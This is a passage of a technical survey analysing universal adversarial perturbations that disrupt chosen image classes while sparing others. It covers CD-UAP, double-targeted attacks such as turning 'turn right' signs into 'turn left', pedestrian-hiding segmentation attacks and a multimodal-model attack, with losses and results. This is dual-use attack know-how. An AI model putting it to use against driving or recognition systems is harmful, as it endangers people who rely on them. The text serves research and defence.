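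The other targets don't test the method on private, specialised data. Even the Caltech-101 classifiers were probably adapted from public models, since accuracies of up to 97% would be very hard to reach from scratch with only 9,146 images. A classifier of industrial X-rays would be a better test. If CLIP doesn't recognise the defects by name, an attacker would need example images of them, and even then CLIP's features might not carry over to the target.

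The access problem also remains partly open for ImageNet classifiers. UnivIntruder can make many kinds of hidden networks predict a chosen class, which earlier universal attacks rarely did. But with a perturbation budget of 16, which is above the usual limit, it fails on about 70% of images.

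## Disrupting chosen classes while sparing the rest

UnivIntruder and the other attacks described so far are designed to disrupt the prediction for every image. The survey's third problem is to find a pattern that the attacker can add to every image but that disrupts predictions only for some classes (the attacked classes) and not for the others (the spared classes).

Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) had already come close to this in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, where they attacked a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. They wanted one pattern that would erase all pedestrians from the output and leave the other labels unchanged. To set the target output, they replaced each pedestrian label with that of the nearest pixel the network had not labeled as pedestrian, so a person standing in front of a building would be labeled as part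 of the building. The method takes all its labels from the network's own predictions, so it needs photographs but no true labels.

The loss has one part for each aim:

Loss = ω · (loss over pedestrian pixels) + (1 − ω) · (loss over all other pixels)

Pedestrians cover a small part of most pictures. If they cover 1% and ω is 0.5, the other pixels have 99 times as much total weight as the pedestrian pixels, and the optimisation mostly protects the background. With ω = 0.9999, the pedestrian pixels have about 100 times as much total weight as the rest. The table gives results at a budget of 10 on validation images from Cityscapes, a collection of driving scenes.

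| ω | Pedestrian pixels hidden (%) | Other pixels preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 41 | 96 |
| 0.9 | 70 | 94 |
| 0.99 | 83 | 91 |
| 0.999 | 88 | 89 |
| 0.9999 | 92 | 86 |

At the last setting, the pattern hides nearly all the pedestrians but also changes about one in seven of the other pixels. Metzen and colleagues concede that the patchy output would probably make a person who looked closely suspicious. On CamVid, another collection of driving scenes, the same pattern hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels and preserved 79.6% of the rest.

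Most of this side damage comes from using one pattern for all images. When Metzen and colleagues computed a new perturbation for each image, they achieved both aims almost perfectly. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021) also describes single-image attacks that remove pedestrians or cars and completely preserve the other classes. But it notes that a car's camera may take 20 pictures a second, which makes it hard to compute a perturbation for each one.

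### Measuring the damage on both sides

A classifier gives one answer for the whole picture, so a selective pattern has to distinguish between pictures instead of between parts of one picture. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, introduced this task and a method for it. The name stands for "class-discriminative universal adversarial perturbation". They measured success by accuracy against the true labels instead of by the fooling ratio:

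D_attacked = accuracy on clean images − accuracy on perturbed images, for the attacked classes

D_spared = the same difference for the spared classes

Gap = D_attacked − D_spared

The attacker wants a large drop in accuracy on the attacked classes and a small one on the spared classes. The gap between the two drops doesn't show how large each one is. A pattern that lowers accuracy by 80 points on the attacked classes and 50 on the spared ones has a gap of 30. A pattern that lowers it by 32 and 2 points has the same gap but is far less noticeable.

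A drop in accuracy also can't exceed the accuracy on clean images, so classes that the network already recognises poorly can look harder to attack than they are. One network recognised 48.4% of images in a group of classes showing people and 75.4% in a group showing flowers. Selective patterns lowered these figures by similar amounts, 32.6 and 30.8 points, but the network lost about two thirds of its accuracy on people and about two fifths on flowers.

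### Why training on the attacked classes alone fails

The simplest approach is to compute an ordinary universal perturbation using only images of the attacked classes. Zhang and colleagues tried this with five attacked classes on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, using the network ResNet-56. Accuracy on those five classes fell by 63.2 percentage points, to 2.0%. Accuracy on the other 95 also fell, by 53.7 points to 16.8%, even though the optimisation used no images from them.

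They leave the reason open. Their later experiment with quilts had a similar result on ImageNet, where a pattern trained on pictures of one class performed almost as well as one trained on pictures of every class.

A linear classifier, in which a pattern shifts a given class's score by the same amount in every image, suggests an explanation. Suppose an attacker wants to disrupt buses while sparing cups and pears, and can choose between two patterns. One raises the "pear" score by 5, and the other lowers the "bus" score by 4. The scores in this invented example are in the order bus, cup, pear.

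| Image | Clean scores | "Pear" raised by 5 | "Bus" lowered by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 8, 5, 4 | 8, 5, 9 (pear) | 4, 5, 4 (cup) |
| Cup | 3, 7, 4 | 3, 7, 9 (pear) | −1, 7, 4 (cup) |

Both patterns make the classifier misclassify the bus, but the first also makes it misclassify the cup. Optimising on bus images alone does not favour the second. Ordinary universal perturbations tend to resemble the first pattern, since they move images from most classes into a few dominant labels.

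In the linear classifier example, lowering the "bus" score changes only "bus" predictions. This also counts against Zhang and colleagues' claim in the CD-UAP paper that a perturbation cannot, even in theory, leave the spared classes completely unaffected, because it is noise. In a deep network, the shift varies from image to image, so some damage to the spared classes is likely, but only experiments can show how much.

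### The clamped loss and the balanced batches

CD-UAP uses a separate loss for each group. For an image of an attacked class, let c be the class that the network predicts without the perturbation, and Lᵢ the logit for class i. The loss is

Loss_attacked = max( L_c(x + v) − maxᵢ≠c Lᵢ(x + v), 0 )

If class c has a logit of 8 and the strongest other class has 5, the loss is 3. Once the other class's logit exceeds c's, the loss is zero and the image stops influencing the optimisation. Zhang and colleagues call this a bounded loss because it is clamped at zero, so lowering c's logit further doesn't reduce it.

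For an image of a spared class, the loss is the usual cross-entropy, −log p_c(x + v), where p_c is the probability of the originally predicted class. This loss never quite reaches zero, so spared images continue to influence the optimisation after attacked images have stopped. The total loss is

Loss = α · Loss_attacked + β · Loss_spared

with both weights normally set to 1. The next table shows why the clamp matters. It compares three losses for the attacked classes, each with and without the cross-entropy loss for the spared ones, in the same CIFAR-100 test. Each entry gives the drop in accuracy on the attacked classes, followed by the drop on the spared ones.

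| Loss on attacked classes | Without sparing loss | With sparing loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 61.2 / 60.2 | 60.4 / 50.5 |
| Logit of class c, no clamp | 63.8 / 55.0 | 63.4 / 47.1 |
| Clamped logit difference | 63.2 / 53.7 | 48.8 / 17.3 |

With the first two losses, adding a sparing loss helped the spared classes by only 8 to 10 points. With the clamped loss, it helped them by 36 points but weakened the attack by 14. Zhang and colleagues suspect that lowering a logit is easier than raising it in a well-trained network, which would let an unclamped attack loss overwhelm the sparing loss.

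CD-UAP takes half of each training batch from the attacked classes and half from the spared ones. If it drew images at random, a batch of 128 would contain only about six from the attacked classes when five out of 100 are attacked. Random batches with the same weights gave drops of only 8.0 and 1.8 points. Giving the attacked images 19 times as much weight brought the drops back to 48.2 and 19.4, so balancing the batch was only slightly better than reweighting it. Balancing probably matters more on ImageNet, because with three attacked classes out of 1,000 and batches of 32, about nine in ten random batches would contain no attacked images.

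When the method attacks every class at a budget of 10, its fooling ratio is 93.7% on VGG-16 and 90.2% on ResNet-152, both higher than the boundary-based algorithm's. The selective attack's weaker results are therefore due to having to spare some classes, not to a weak optimiser.

### Results on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues attacked groups of three ImageNet classes with a budget of 15 rather than the usual 10. The table gives the drops in accuracy, in percentage points, for two of the four networks they tested.

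| Attacked group | ResNet-50, attacked | ResNet-50, spared | VGG-16, attacked | VGG-16, spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 65.3 | 16.8 | 69.3 | 17.7 |
| Sharks | 66.7 | 16.1 | 53.3 | 16.8 |
| Frogs | 52.0 | 18.5 | 46.0 | 19.5 |
| Racket, radiator, radio | 46.7 | 17.1 | 42.7 | 18.5 |
| Space objects | 43.3 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 18.5 |

In most cases, the attack clearly lowers accuracy more on the chosen classes than on the rest. On ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 18.7% for aircraft and from 76.1% to about 59% for the other 997 classes. The best result was on ResNet-152, where accuracy fell by 78.7 points for aircraft and 16.1 points for the other classes.

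The exception is space objects on VGG-16, where the gap is 1.5 points. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so each attacked group has 150 test images, and 1.5 points is about two images. Zhang and colleagues describe the gap as "non-trivial" in all their results, but a gap this small shows no real selectivity.

The damage to the spared classes ranged from 12.9 to 20.4 points across all four networks and five groups. It varied much less than the damage to the attacked classes.

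### Would a user notice?

The main argument for selective attacks is that they are hard to notice. But the ImageNet results show that they also disrupt classes they are meant to spare, which contradicts the claim in Zhang and colleagues' survey that a system under such an attack would misbehave only on images from an attacked class.

Suppose that a ResNet-50 classifier receives images from all 1,000 classes equally often. The three aircraft classes make up 0.3% of the images, and the rest make up 99.7%. The loss of overall accuracy is

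0.003 × 65.3 + 0.997 × 16.8 ≈ 0.2 + 16.8 = 17.0 points

Almost 99% of the lost accuracy comes from the classes the attacker meant to spare. A user of the classifier would see its errors rise from about 24 to about 41 in every 100 images, and hardly any of the new errors would involve aircraft.

If the attacked classes are more common, they account for more of the loss in accuracy, but the overall loss also grows. Attacked and spared classes contribute equally to the loss when about 20% of the images are aircraft, and accuracy then falls by about 27 points.

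Even so, the perturbation is less noticeable than an ordinary universal one, which would ruin most predictions. The owner might also blame a moderate loss of accuracy across many classes on poor light or a dirty lens rather than suspect an attack. But the loss would give the owner reason to investigate, and checking accuracy class by class would show that the classifier recognised fewer than one aircraft in five. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether people notice these effects.

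They say that an attacker can make the attack stealthier but weaker by increasing β, the weight on sparing the other classes. They give no results for this, but two of their CIFAR-100 experiments show roughly how much weaker the attack might become. The "overall" column is calculated as if all classes were equally frequent.

| Version | Attacked | Spared | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.8 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
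| Plain logit as the sparing loss | 23.4 | 7.2 | 8.0 |
| Random batches | 8.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

Random batches have the same effect as a much heavier weight on sparing, because 95% of their images come from spared classes. An overall drop of 2 points could easily go unnoticed, but the network still recognises 57.2% of the attacked images, down from 65.2% before the attack, so the attacker gains very little.

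A carefully chosen β might give a better compromise, since neither experiment was an attempt to find one. In the segmentation attack, Metzen and colleagues reduced the share of damaged background pixels from 14% to 6% while still hiding 70% of the pedestrian pixels. Pixels and whole images aren't comparable, but this result is a good reason to measure the trade-off for classifiers before accepting or rejecting the claim of stealth.

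### How many classes, and which ones

Attacking more classes generally made the perturbation less selective. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-56, the drops were 49.0 and 16.5 points for five attacked classes, 39.7 and 22.0 for ten, and 34.9 and 22.4 for 20. The gap fell from 32 points to 18 and then to 13. (The result for five classes differs slightly from the earlier 48.8 and 17.3, presumably because it comes from a separate run.)

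Zhang and colleagues conclude that the task becomes harder as the number of attacked classes grows, but their results support this only up to a point. On CIFAR-100, the perturbation became more selective again when they attacked more than 90 of the 100 classes. On CIFAR-10, the largest gaps in accuracy loss between attacked and spared classes came from attacking seven of the ten classes. With ResNet-20, one choice of seven classes lowered accuracy by 81.3 points on those classes and by 4.7 on the other three.

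The linear example suggests why. If the attacker wants to spare only pears, raising the "pear" score works well, because buses and cups are then misclassified as pears while pears are still classified correctly. When few classes must be spared, a selective attack is close to an ordinary universal attack whose dominant labels are the spared classes. Zhang and colleagues don't report which wrong labels the images received, so this explanation is untested.

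The choice of classes matters at least as much as their number. CIFAR-100 has 20 groups of five related classes, and Zhang and colleagues attacked each group separately. On ResNet-56, the gap ranged from 6.6 points for flowers to 55.5 for natural outdoor scenes and averaged 34. Two arbitrary sets of five classes had gaps of 25 and 32, so attacking related classes seems to help only a little, if at all.

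Targeting the group that shows people comes closest to an attack on pedestrians. On ResNet-56, this lowered accuracy by 32.6 points for people and 14.9 points for the other classes. An attacker trying to hide people would have made this classifier miss about two thirds of those it normally recognises, but would also have damaged its performance on everything else.

### The images a selective attack needs

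In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues drew both groups of images from the target network's training set, using every image the network had classified correctly. They also ran a test with only 100 images per class, less than a tenth of the ImageNet training set.

| Training images | Attacked | Spared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 65.3 | 16.8 | 48.5 |
| 100 per class | 52.0 | 14.6 | 37.5 |

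These results are for aircraft on ResNet-50. With fewer images, the attack's effect on aircraft fell by 13 points, while the spared classes did slightly better. This is probably because the attacked group shrank to at most 300 images, and the pattern partly fitted those particular photographs. Metzen and colleagues had the same problem. Their pattern hid nearly all the pedestrian pixels in its training images, whatever the size of the training set, but fewer in new ones.

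One hundred images per class amounts to about 100,000 photographs from the target's own training set, ten times as many as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used in their main experiment. An attacker may not need images of all 997 spared classes, since a varied sample might protect the others too. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this or try photographs from another collection.

The data-free methods don't transfer easily to this task. GD-UAP's loss doesn't involve classes, so it offers no way to treat aircraft differently from frogs, and noise or jigsaw images don't belong to any class that an attacker could spare. Class impressions are more promising because the attacker generates each one for a chosen class, so they could represent both the targeted and the spared classes without real images. It is an open question whether they resemble real images closely enough to protect the spared classes.

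### Transfer to other networks

An attacker without the target's weights would have to compute the selective pattern on a surrogate model. Zhang and colleagues tested this for aircraft, using two VGG networks and two ResNets. A pattern computed on VGG-16 lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 2.0 points on aircraft and 1.6 points on the other classes.

Zhang and colleagues' results table appears to contain an error. In every row for patterns computed on VGG-16, it lists a clean accuracy of 78.0% on aircraft, whichever network they attacked. That is VGG-16's own accuracy, while another part of the table gives ResNet-50's as 84.0%. If they subtracted the perturbed accuracy from the wrong clean accuracy, the reported drops are also wrong.

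They can be corrected under that assumption. Subtracting the drop of 2.0 points from the listed accuracy of 78.0% shows that ResNet-50 recognised 76.0% of the perturbed aircraft. Measured from its own accuracy of 84.0%, the drop is 8.0 points. The same calculation for the spared classes gives a drop of 6.1 points (76.1 − 70.0). The table gives the corrected drops for seven pairs of networks.

| Computed on | Used on | Published gap | Attacked, corrected | Spared, corrected | Corrected gap |
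|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | VGG-19 | 25.9 | 43.3 | 14.9 | 28.5 |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | 0.4 | 8.0 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 25.3 | 41.3 | 17.5 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | 13.8 | 22.7 | 9.1 | 13.6 |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | 29.3 | 46.7 | 18.7 | 28.0 |
| ResNet-152 | ResNet-50 | 19.5 | 32.7 | 13.0 | 19.7 |

The corrected drops are more plausible. If the published figures were right, a pattern from VGG-16 at a budget of 15 would have lowered ResNet-152's accuracy on the spared classes by only 0.02 points. The corrected loss of 6.7 points is much easier to believe, because even a random pattern at a budget of 10 changes about 9% of that network's predictions.

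A gap of 1.9 points is about three of the 150 aircraft images, so the pattern from VGG-16 is not meaningfully selective on either ResNet. It does little damage, and that damage is spread almost evenly over all classes.

Transfer is much better in the other direction, where patterns from the ResNets kept a gap of 24 to 28 points on the VGG networks. Zhang and colleagues observe that selective patterns tend to transfer well within a family of networks, but this describes the VGG pair better than the ResNets, since the pattern from ResNet-50 was less selective on ResNet-152 than on VGG-16. T-UAP's results showed the same asymmetry for ordinary universal perturbations. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture therefore can't count on a pattern staying selective.

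### Later selective attacks

Zhang and colleagues soon extended CD-UAP to make the network misclassify images of the attacked class as a chosen sink class. Some other papers have similar titles but a different aim. Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, compute a pattern for one class directly from the network's weights, without any images. The survey lists this method as class-discriminative, but its stated goal is only to disrupt the chosen class. A perturbation trained for one class does not necessarily spare the rest. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) notes that class-wise perturbations still attack other classes very effectively.

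*Semantic Router* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) goes further than CD-UAP by training one perturbation to produce a different false answer for each of several categories of image. It attacks multimodal language models, which answer questions about images in text. The survey had considered a similar result unlikely, in which a single perturbation sends different images to different wrong classes. On Qwen2.5-VL, the success rate was 93% with two answers, 77% with three, 61% with four and 66% with five.

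Li and colleagues explain this with an approximation. If φ is the model's image encoder, the features of a perturbed image are roughly

φ(x + v) ≈ φ(v) + J(v)x

The first term depends only on the perturbation and moves every image to the same distant region of the feature space. The second pushes each image in a slightly different direction depending on its content. J(v), the Jacobian matrix at v, measures how strongly the encoder still responds to the image once the perturbation is present. The approximation treats the image as a small change to the perturbation, although the image usually contains much larger values. Li and colleagues present the analysis as qualitative.

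Their measurements on another model, LLaVA-1.5, are consistent with this. The features of the perturbed images surrounded those of the perturbation alone, but images from each category formed a separate cluster. Zhang and colleagues had concluded from their correlation analysis that images behave like noise to a universal perturbation. The clusters show that even when the perturbation dominates, an image can still affect the features enough to determine the answer, as a selective perturbation requires.

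To give two images different answers, the perturbation must move their features far enough apart, but the encoder can stretch the distance between two inputs only by a certain factor. Li and colleagues infer that similar images, such as frames from the same dashboard camera, are harder to separate. Their formal result doesn't prove that an attack on similar images is impossible, because it rules out reaching only one particular set of target features, and other features might produce the same answers.

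*Semantic Router* doesn't solve class sparing, because its loss rewards the chosen false answers but has no term that protects images outside the attacked categories. The attack also needs the model's weights and images from each category. Its main example uses a frame pasted onto the picture instead of a faint pattern, so the success rates are weak evidence of what is possible within CD-UAP's perturbation budget.

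These attacks have also not been shown to work through a real camera, where a selective pattern would be most useful. Zhang and colleagues added their patterns digitally, as did Metzen and colleagues, who acknowledge that their method needs precise control over the digital image. Xu and Singh (2022) point out in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* that a perturbation may be rotated, rescaled or changed in contrast before it reaches the network, and that ordinary methods don't account for this. Such changes are a greater risk for a selective pattern, because they could weaken its effect on the attacked classes, increase the damage to the spared ones, or both.

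Nobody seems to have published a universal attack on classifiers that spares chosen classes and either works without real images or finds its perturbation by querying the target model. An attacker with query access could count label changes separately for the attacked and spared classes and reward only those in the attacked classes, but would need enough images from both groups to make the counts reliable.

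## Moving one class into another chosen class

CD-UAP can make a network misclassify aircraft, but the attacker has no say in what the network mistakes them for. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, added that control. Their attack tries to move the images of one attacked class, the source class, into one sink class while leaving the predictions for all other classes alone. They give the example of a pattern that makes a classifier read "turn right" signs as "turn left" but doesn't affect how it reads other signs. (Weng and colleagues describe CD-UAP as an extension of this attack, but CD-UAP came first and Benz and colleagues built on it.)

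### The three loss terms

Two terms apply to images of the source class, and both come from earlier attacks. The source term is CD-UAP's clamped loss: the source logit's lead over the strongest other logit, or zero if it has no lead. The sink term has the same form as the loss in Zhang and colleagues' 2020 sink-class attack. It falls until the sink class leads every other class by a margin, D, and then stays at −D. The sparing term, as in CD-UAP, is the cross-entropy that keeps images of the spared classes in their original classes. The total is

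Loss = Loss_source + Loss_sink + α · Loss_spared

Here are invented logits for a picture of a "turn right" sign at three stages of training, with "turn left" as the sink class and D = 2.

| Stage | Turn right | Turn left | Ahead only | Source term | Sink term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Middle | 6 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| End | 5 | 9 | 6 | 0 | −2 |

In the middle stage, the network no longer predicts "turn right", so the source term is satisfied, but it predicts "ahead only" instead of "turn left". Only the sink term still pushes the image towards "turn left". At the end, "turn left" leads by 3, which exceeds the margin, so the image stops influencing the pattern.

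A larger margin makes the attacker's pattern more likely to work on new images, because it leaves some room for error. But as Benz and colleagues increased D, the share of source images reaching the sink class levelled off, while the share of other images that also reached it kept rising almost linearly.

The weight α sets how much the sparing term counts, and is 1 in the main experiments. As in CD-UAP, each batch is half source images and half images from other classes.

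### Results on five datasets

Benz and colleagues chose ten random pairs of source and sink classes for each dataset. They computed the patterns with full access to the network, using training images that the network classified correctly. Their budget was 15 instead of the usual 10. In the table, "success" is the percentage of source images that the network assigns to the sink class, and "leakage" is the percentage of images from the spared classes that it assigns to the sink class. Both are averages over the ten pairs.

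| Dataset | Classes | Network | Success | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | VGG-16 | 78.6 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ResNet-20 | 81.7 | 24.7 |
| GTSRB, German traffic signs | 43 | VGG-16 | 86.7 | 1.2 |
| GTSRB | 43 | ResNet-20 | 78.3 | 1.6 |
| EuroSAT, land use from satellites | 10 | ResNet-50 | 95.9 | 26.6 |
| EuroSAT | 10 | Inception-V3 | 94.2 | 30.6 |
| YCB, objects for robots to handle | 98 | ResNet-50 | 99.5 | 31.9 |
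| YCB | 98 | Inception-V3 | 99.8 | 27.5 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | VGG-16 | 76.2 | 17.6 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | ResNet-50 | 73.4 | 16.7 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | Inception-V3 | 73.2 | 13.7 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | MobileNet-V2 | 77.2 | 17.2 |

On ImageNet, the attack moved about 75% of source images and 16% of all others into the sink class. The gap between the two groups was clear on every dataset.

Leakage understates the harm to the spared classes because it ignores spared images that move to other wrong classes. *Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023) instead defines leakage as the share of spared images that the network misclassifies in any way. Benz and colleagues report neither this figure nor the loss of accuracy, so their 16% cannot be compared with the accuracy losses for CD-UAP. They also tested only networks whose weights they had, and patterns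 that must move images into one sink class usually transfer poorly to other networks.

### An earlier attack with the same aim

*Label Universal Targeted Attack* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2019) had described an attack with the same goal a year earlier. It also fills half of each batch with source images and half with images it tries to spare, but it uses cross-entropy for both groups, without a clamp. It rescales the gradient from the spared images to match the typical size of the gradient from the source images.

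They attacked the same four types of ImageNet network at the same budget of 15, but with ten different pairs of classes. Depending on the network, success averaged 71% to 86% and leakage 24% to 37%. Benz and colleagues had about half as much leakage, but their success was roughly 4 percentage points lower. They don't compare the two attacks, and this comparison is approximate because the pairs differ.

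When Akhtar and colleagues removed the part of their method that protects spared images, leakage rose by 18.5% on VGG-16 and by 63.6% on Inception-V3. It is unclear whether these are percentage points or relative increases. If they are relative, the protection was quite weak on VGG-16, lowering leakage only from about 35% to 30%.

*Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (2021), an extended version of the work, adds a comparison with an older generator-based attack that has no such protection. The older attack originally moved only 10% to 15% of source images. The paper improved it and stopped its training once its leakage equalled that of the paper's own attack. The improved version moved an average of 58% to 65% of source images.

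Some pairs of classes are much easier than others. In the tests by Benz and colleagues, turning photocopiers into castles worked on 86% to 96% of images, depending on the network, while turning theatre curtains into "brass" worked on 58% to 74%. The evidence that similar classes make easier pairs is mixed. Xu and Singh report that it is easier to turn one dog into another than perfume into a padlock. But photocopiers look nothing like castles, and the most closely related ImageNet pair, fireboat to aircraft carrier, had below-average success, though it also had the lowest leakage on three of the four networks.

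Another of Akhtar and colleagues' experiments suggests that the source class matters more than the sink. They set no limit on the pattern's length and measured how long it had to be to move 95% of the training images of one vehicle class into another on MobileNet-V2. The average length across the four possible sinks was about 3,900 for airships and 6,600 for school buses. The choice of sink made much less difference, with averages across the four possible sources ranging from about 5,000 to 5,400.

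### Why traffic signs had so little leakage

The best result on traffic signs came from moving "end of previous limitation" into "end of no passing". VGG-16 assigned 100% of the source images and 1.1% of the others to the sink class. Both signs are pale discs crossed by dark diagonal lines, which may have helped, but leakage was below 5% for all ten pairs on both networks.

Benz and colleagues suggest that images within a sign class vary so little that a selective attack is relatively easy. They call this speculation and did not test it.

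The way the dataset was built gives the idea some support. According to the *GTSRB dataset* website, each training class consists of "tracks", each containing 30 images of one physical sign. The images were taken from a car as it drove past the sign, and a class needed only nine tracks to be included (Stallkamp, 2011). Many images in a class are therefore near copies of one another.

However, two other results count against it. Many YCB classes are single objects, such as "cups type f" or "toy airplane part k", so their pictures should also vary little. The attack succeeded on almost every source image there, but leakage was around 30%. Small variation may help explain high success on the source class without explaining low leakage.

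By contrast, when Akhtar and colleagues attacked a face-recognition network, it labelled 81.6% of one person's photographs with another person's name, and leakage was only 1.9%. Although photographs of one person vary considerably in expression and lighting, the researchers conjecture that leakage was low because the faces fill most of the picture, so irrelevant background has less influence on the pattern.

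That would also fit the traffic signs, since the dataset's images are cropped to the sign with a border of about 10%. It fits the satellite images less well, because land use presumably covers most of each picture and leakage was still 27% to 31%. Neither explanation accounts for all the results. Repeating the attack on the same signs with looser crops would be a simple test of the second explanation.

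### Removing one term at a time

Benz and colleagues tested their loss on ResNet-50 for ImageNet and ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. The table lists success, then leakage, as percentages averaged over four pairs.

| Loss | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 80.5 / 17.9 | 82.9 / 26.3 |
| No sparing term | 98.0 / 74.5 | 99.6 / 98.7 |
| No sink term | 0.0 / 0.1 | 15.3 / 4.2 |
| No source term | 85.0 / 27.0 | 87.6 / 35.3 |
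| Cross-entropy for the source images | 83.5 / 24.0 | 85.9 / 49.3 |

Without the sparing term, the pattern becomes close to an ordinary sink-class attack. On CIFAR-10 it moved practically all images, although it had been trained only on source-class images. Without the sink term, hardly any images reached the sink class, because nothing directed them there.

Removing the source term raised leakage by 9 points on both datasets, even though any image that reaches the sink class has necessarily left the source class. This is possibly because the sink term also lowers the source logit while that logit is the highest. With both terms, the optimisation therefore pushes the source logit down twice as hard as the sink term pushes the sink logit up. Without the source term, the attack depends more on raising the sink logit, which tends to move images of every class into the sink class, as in the linear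 example with buses, cups and pears.

Of the five losses, the full loss gave the largest gap between success and leakage, and Benz and colleagues call it the best. Three of the other four moved more source images, though.

### Trading success for less leakage

The attacker can adjust the weight α to make the attack stronger or more selective. Zhang and colleagues had not measured this trade-off for CD-UAP.

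| α | ImageNet, success | ImageNet, leakage | CIFAR-10, success | CIFAR-10, leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.0 | 60.6 | 98.0 | 68.4 |
| 0.5 | 94.0 | 31.5 | 90.1 | 37.8 |
| 1 | 94.0 | 21.4 | 84.6 | 28.0 |
| 2 | 90.0 | 9.0 | 70.8 | 15.3 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 29.4 | 5.1 |

On ImageNet, doubling α from 1 to 2 more than halved leakage and lowered the success rate by only 4 percentage points, or two of the 50 test images in the source class. At α = 10, the attack stopped working. Benz and colleagues tested no values between 2 and 10, so the best setting may be above 2.

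These figures are probably too favourable to the attacker. The results for α = 1 are identical to those for a single pair on each dataset (photocopier to castle on ImageNet and deer to frog on CIFAR-10), so the test seems to have used only one pair per dataset. Photocopier to castle was the easiest of the ten pairs on ResNet-50, with 94% success compared with an average of 73%. The same change might reduce success much more for a harder pair, as it did for the CIFAR-10 pair.

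A smaller budget might also help a cautious attacker. In a separate test on ImageNet, success rose sharply between budgets of 2.5 and 10 and then levelled off at about 90%, while leakage rose more steadily. Much of the effect of raising the budget from 10 to 15 may therefore have been to move images the attacker wanted to leave alone.

### How many images the attack needs

Benz and colleagues also varied the number of training images per class. These are the results for ImageNet, in per cent.

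| Images per class | Success | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.0 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 64.0 | 4.3 |
| 250 | 86.0 | 12.5 |
| 500 | 94.0 | 19.0 |
| 1,000 | 96.0 | 17.7 |

They conclude that the attack still works reasonably well with 50 images, although it moved only half of the source images. Leakage fell even more steeply. With few source images, the pattern can probably satisfy both source terms on all of them early in training. Those images then stop contributing, and the sparing term controls the remaining steps.

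As with CD-UAP, an attacker who covers every class still uses a large number of photographs, 50,000 in this case. The experiment reduced both groups together, so it doesn't show whether the attack needs that many images of the spared classes.

### Base rates

Success and leakage are percentages of two groups of very different sizes. Suppose that an ImageNet classifier receives one image from each of its 1,000 classes. One image belongs to the source class and 998 belong to spared classes, leaving out the sink class itself. With success of 75% and leakage of 16%, the number of other images that enter the sink class for every source image is

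(998 × 0.16) / (1 × 0.75) ≈ 213

The sink class would normally receive about one image in 1,000, but under this attack it receives about one in six. An owner who simply counted how often the classifier gave each answer would see that something was badly wrong and which class was affected. Benz and colleagues say the attack raises little suspicion, and they judge its selectivity by the gap between the two percentages. The gap does not reveal this problem because it is not adjusted for the number of classes.

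The next table repeats the calculation for other results, again assuming that all classes are equally common.

| Case | Success | Leakage | Other images per source image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, average | 75 | 16 | 213 |
| ImageNet, α = 2 | 90.0 | 9.0 | 100 |
| ImageNet, 50 images per class | 50.0 | 2.9 | 58 |
| YCB, ResNet-50 | 99.5 | 31.9 | 31 |
| EuroSAT, ResNet-50 | 95.9 | 26.6 | 2.2 |
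| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 78.6 | 18.8 | 1.9 |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 86.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The traffic-sign dataset is the only one where most images entering the sink class come from the source class, so the claim of stealth is plausible there, at least by this count. On ImageNet, even with the favourable setting of α = 2, the perturbation moves 100 images from other classes into the sink class for every one from the source class.

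Real images are not spread evenly over classes, and a more common source class supplies a larger share of the images that enter the sink class. At the average ImageNet rates, the source class would have to make up about 18% of all images to supply half of those entering the sink class.

### Several source classes

Benz and colleagues extended the attack to move three source classes into one sink class, for example wigs, photocopiers and flagpoles into "castle". The extended attack was weaker and less selective. Over four such groups and the four ImageNet networks, success averaged 67% and leakage 26%, compared with 75% and 16% for a single source class.

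For photocopiers alone on ResNet-50, the rates were 94% and 21%. Adding wigs and flagpoles changed them to 79% and 29%. Benz and colleagues also tried sending several source classes to several different sinks. They report "limited success" but give no figures.

### The printed patch

A faint pattern over the whole image is hard to apply outside a computer. Akhtar and colleagues printed photographs with the pattern already added and showed them to a webcam, choosing images on which the pattern was relatively visible. This tests whether the pattern still works after printing, but an attacker can't add a pattern to a real object this way.

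Benz and colleagues instead computed a patch that can be placed next to an object. They confined the perturbation to a circle but let its pixels take any valid colour, so the patch is small in area but plainly visible. They attacked VGG-16, and the table gives the rates on ImageNet images.

| Source and sink | Success (%) | Leakage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hammer to hummingbird | 80.0 | 42.7 |
| Screwdriver to go-kart | 92.0 | 44.9 |
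| Coffee mug to chocolate sauce | 96.0 | 41.6 |

The patch is much less selective than the faint patterns. With 1,000 equally common classes, it would send between 430 and 530 other images into the sink class for every source image.

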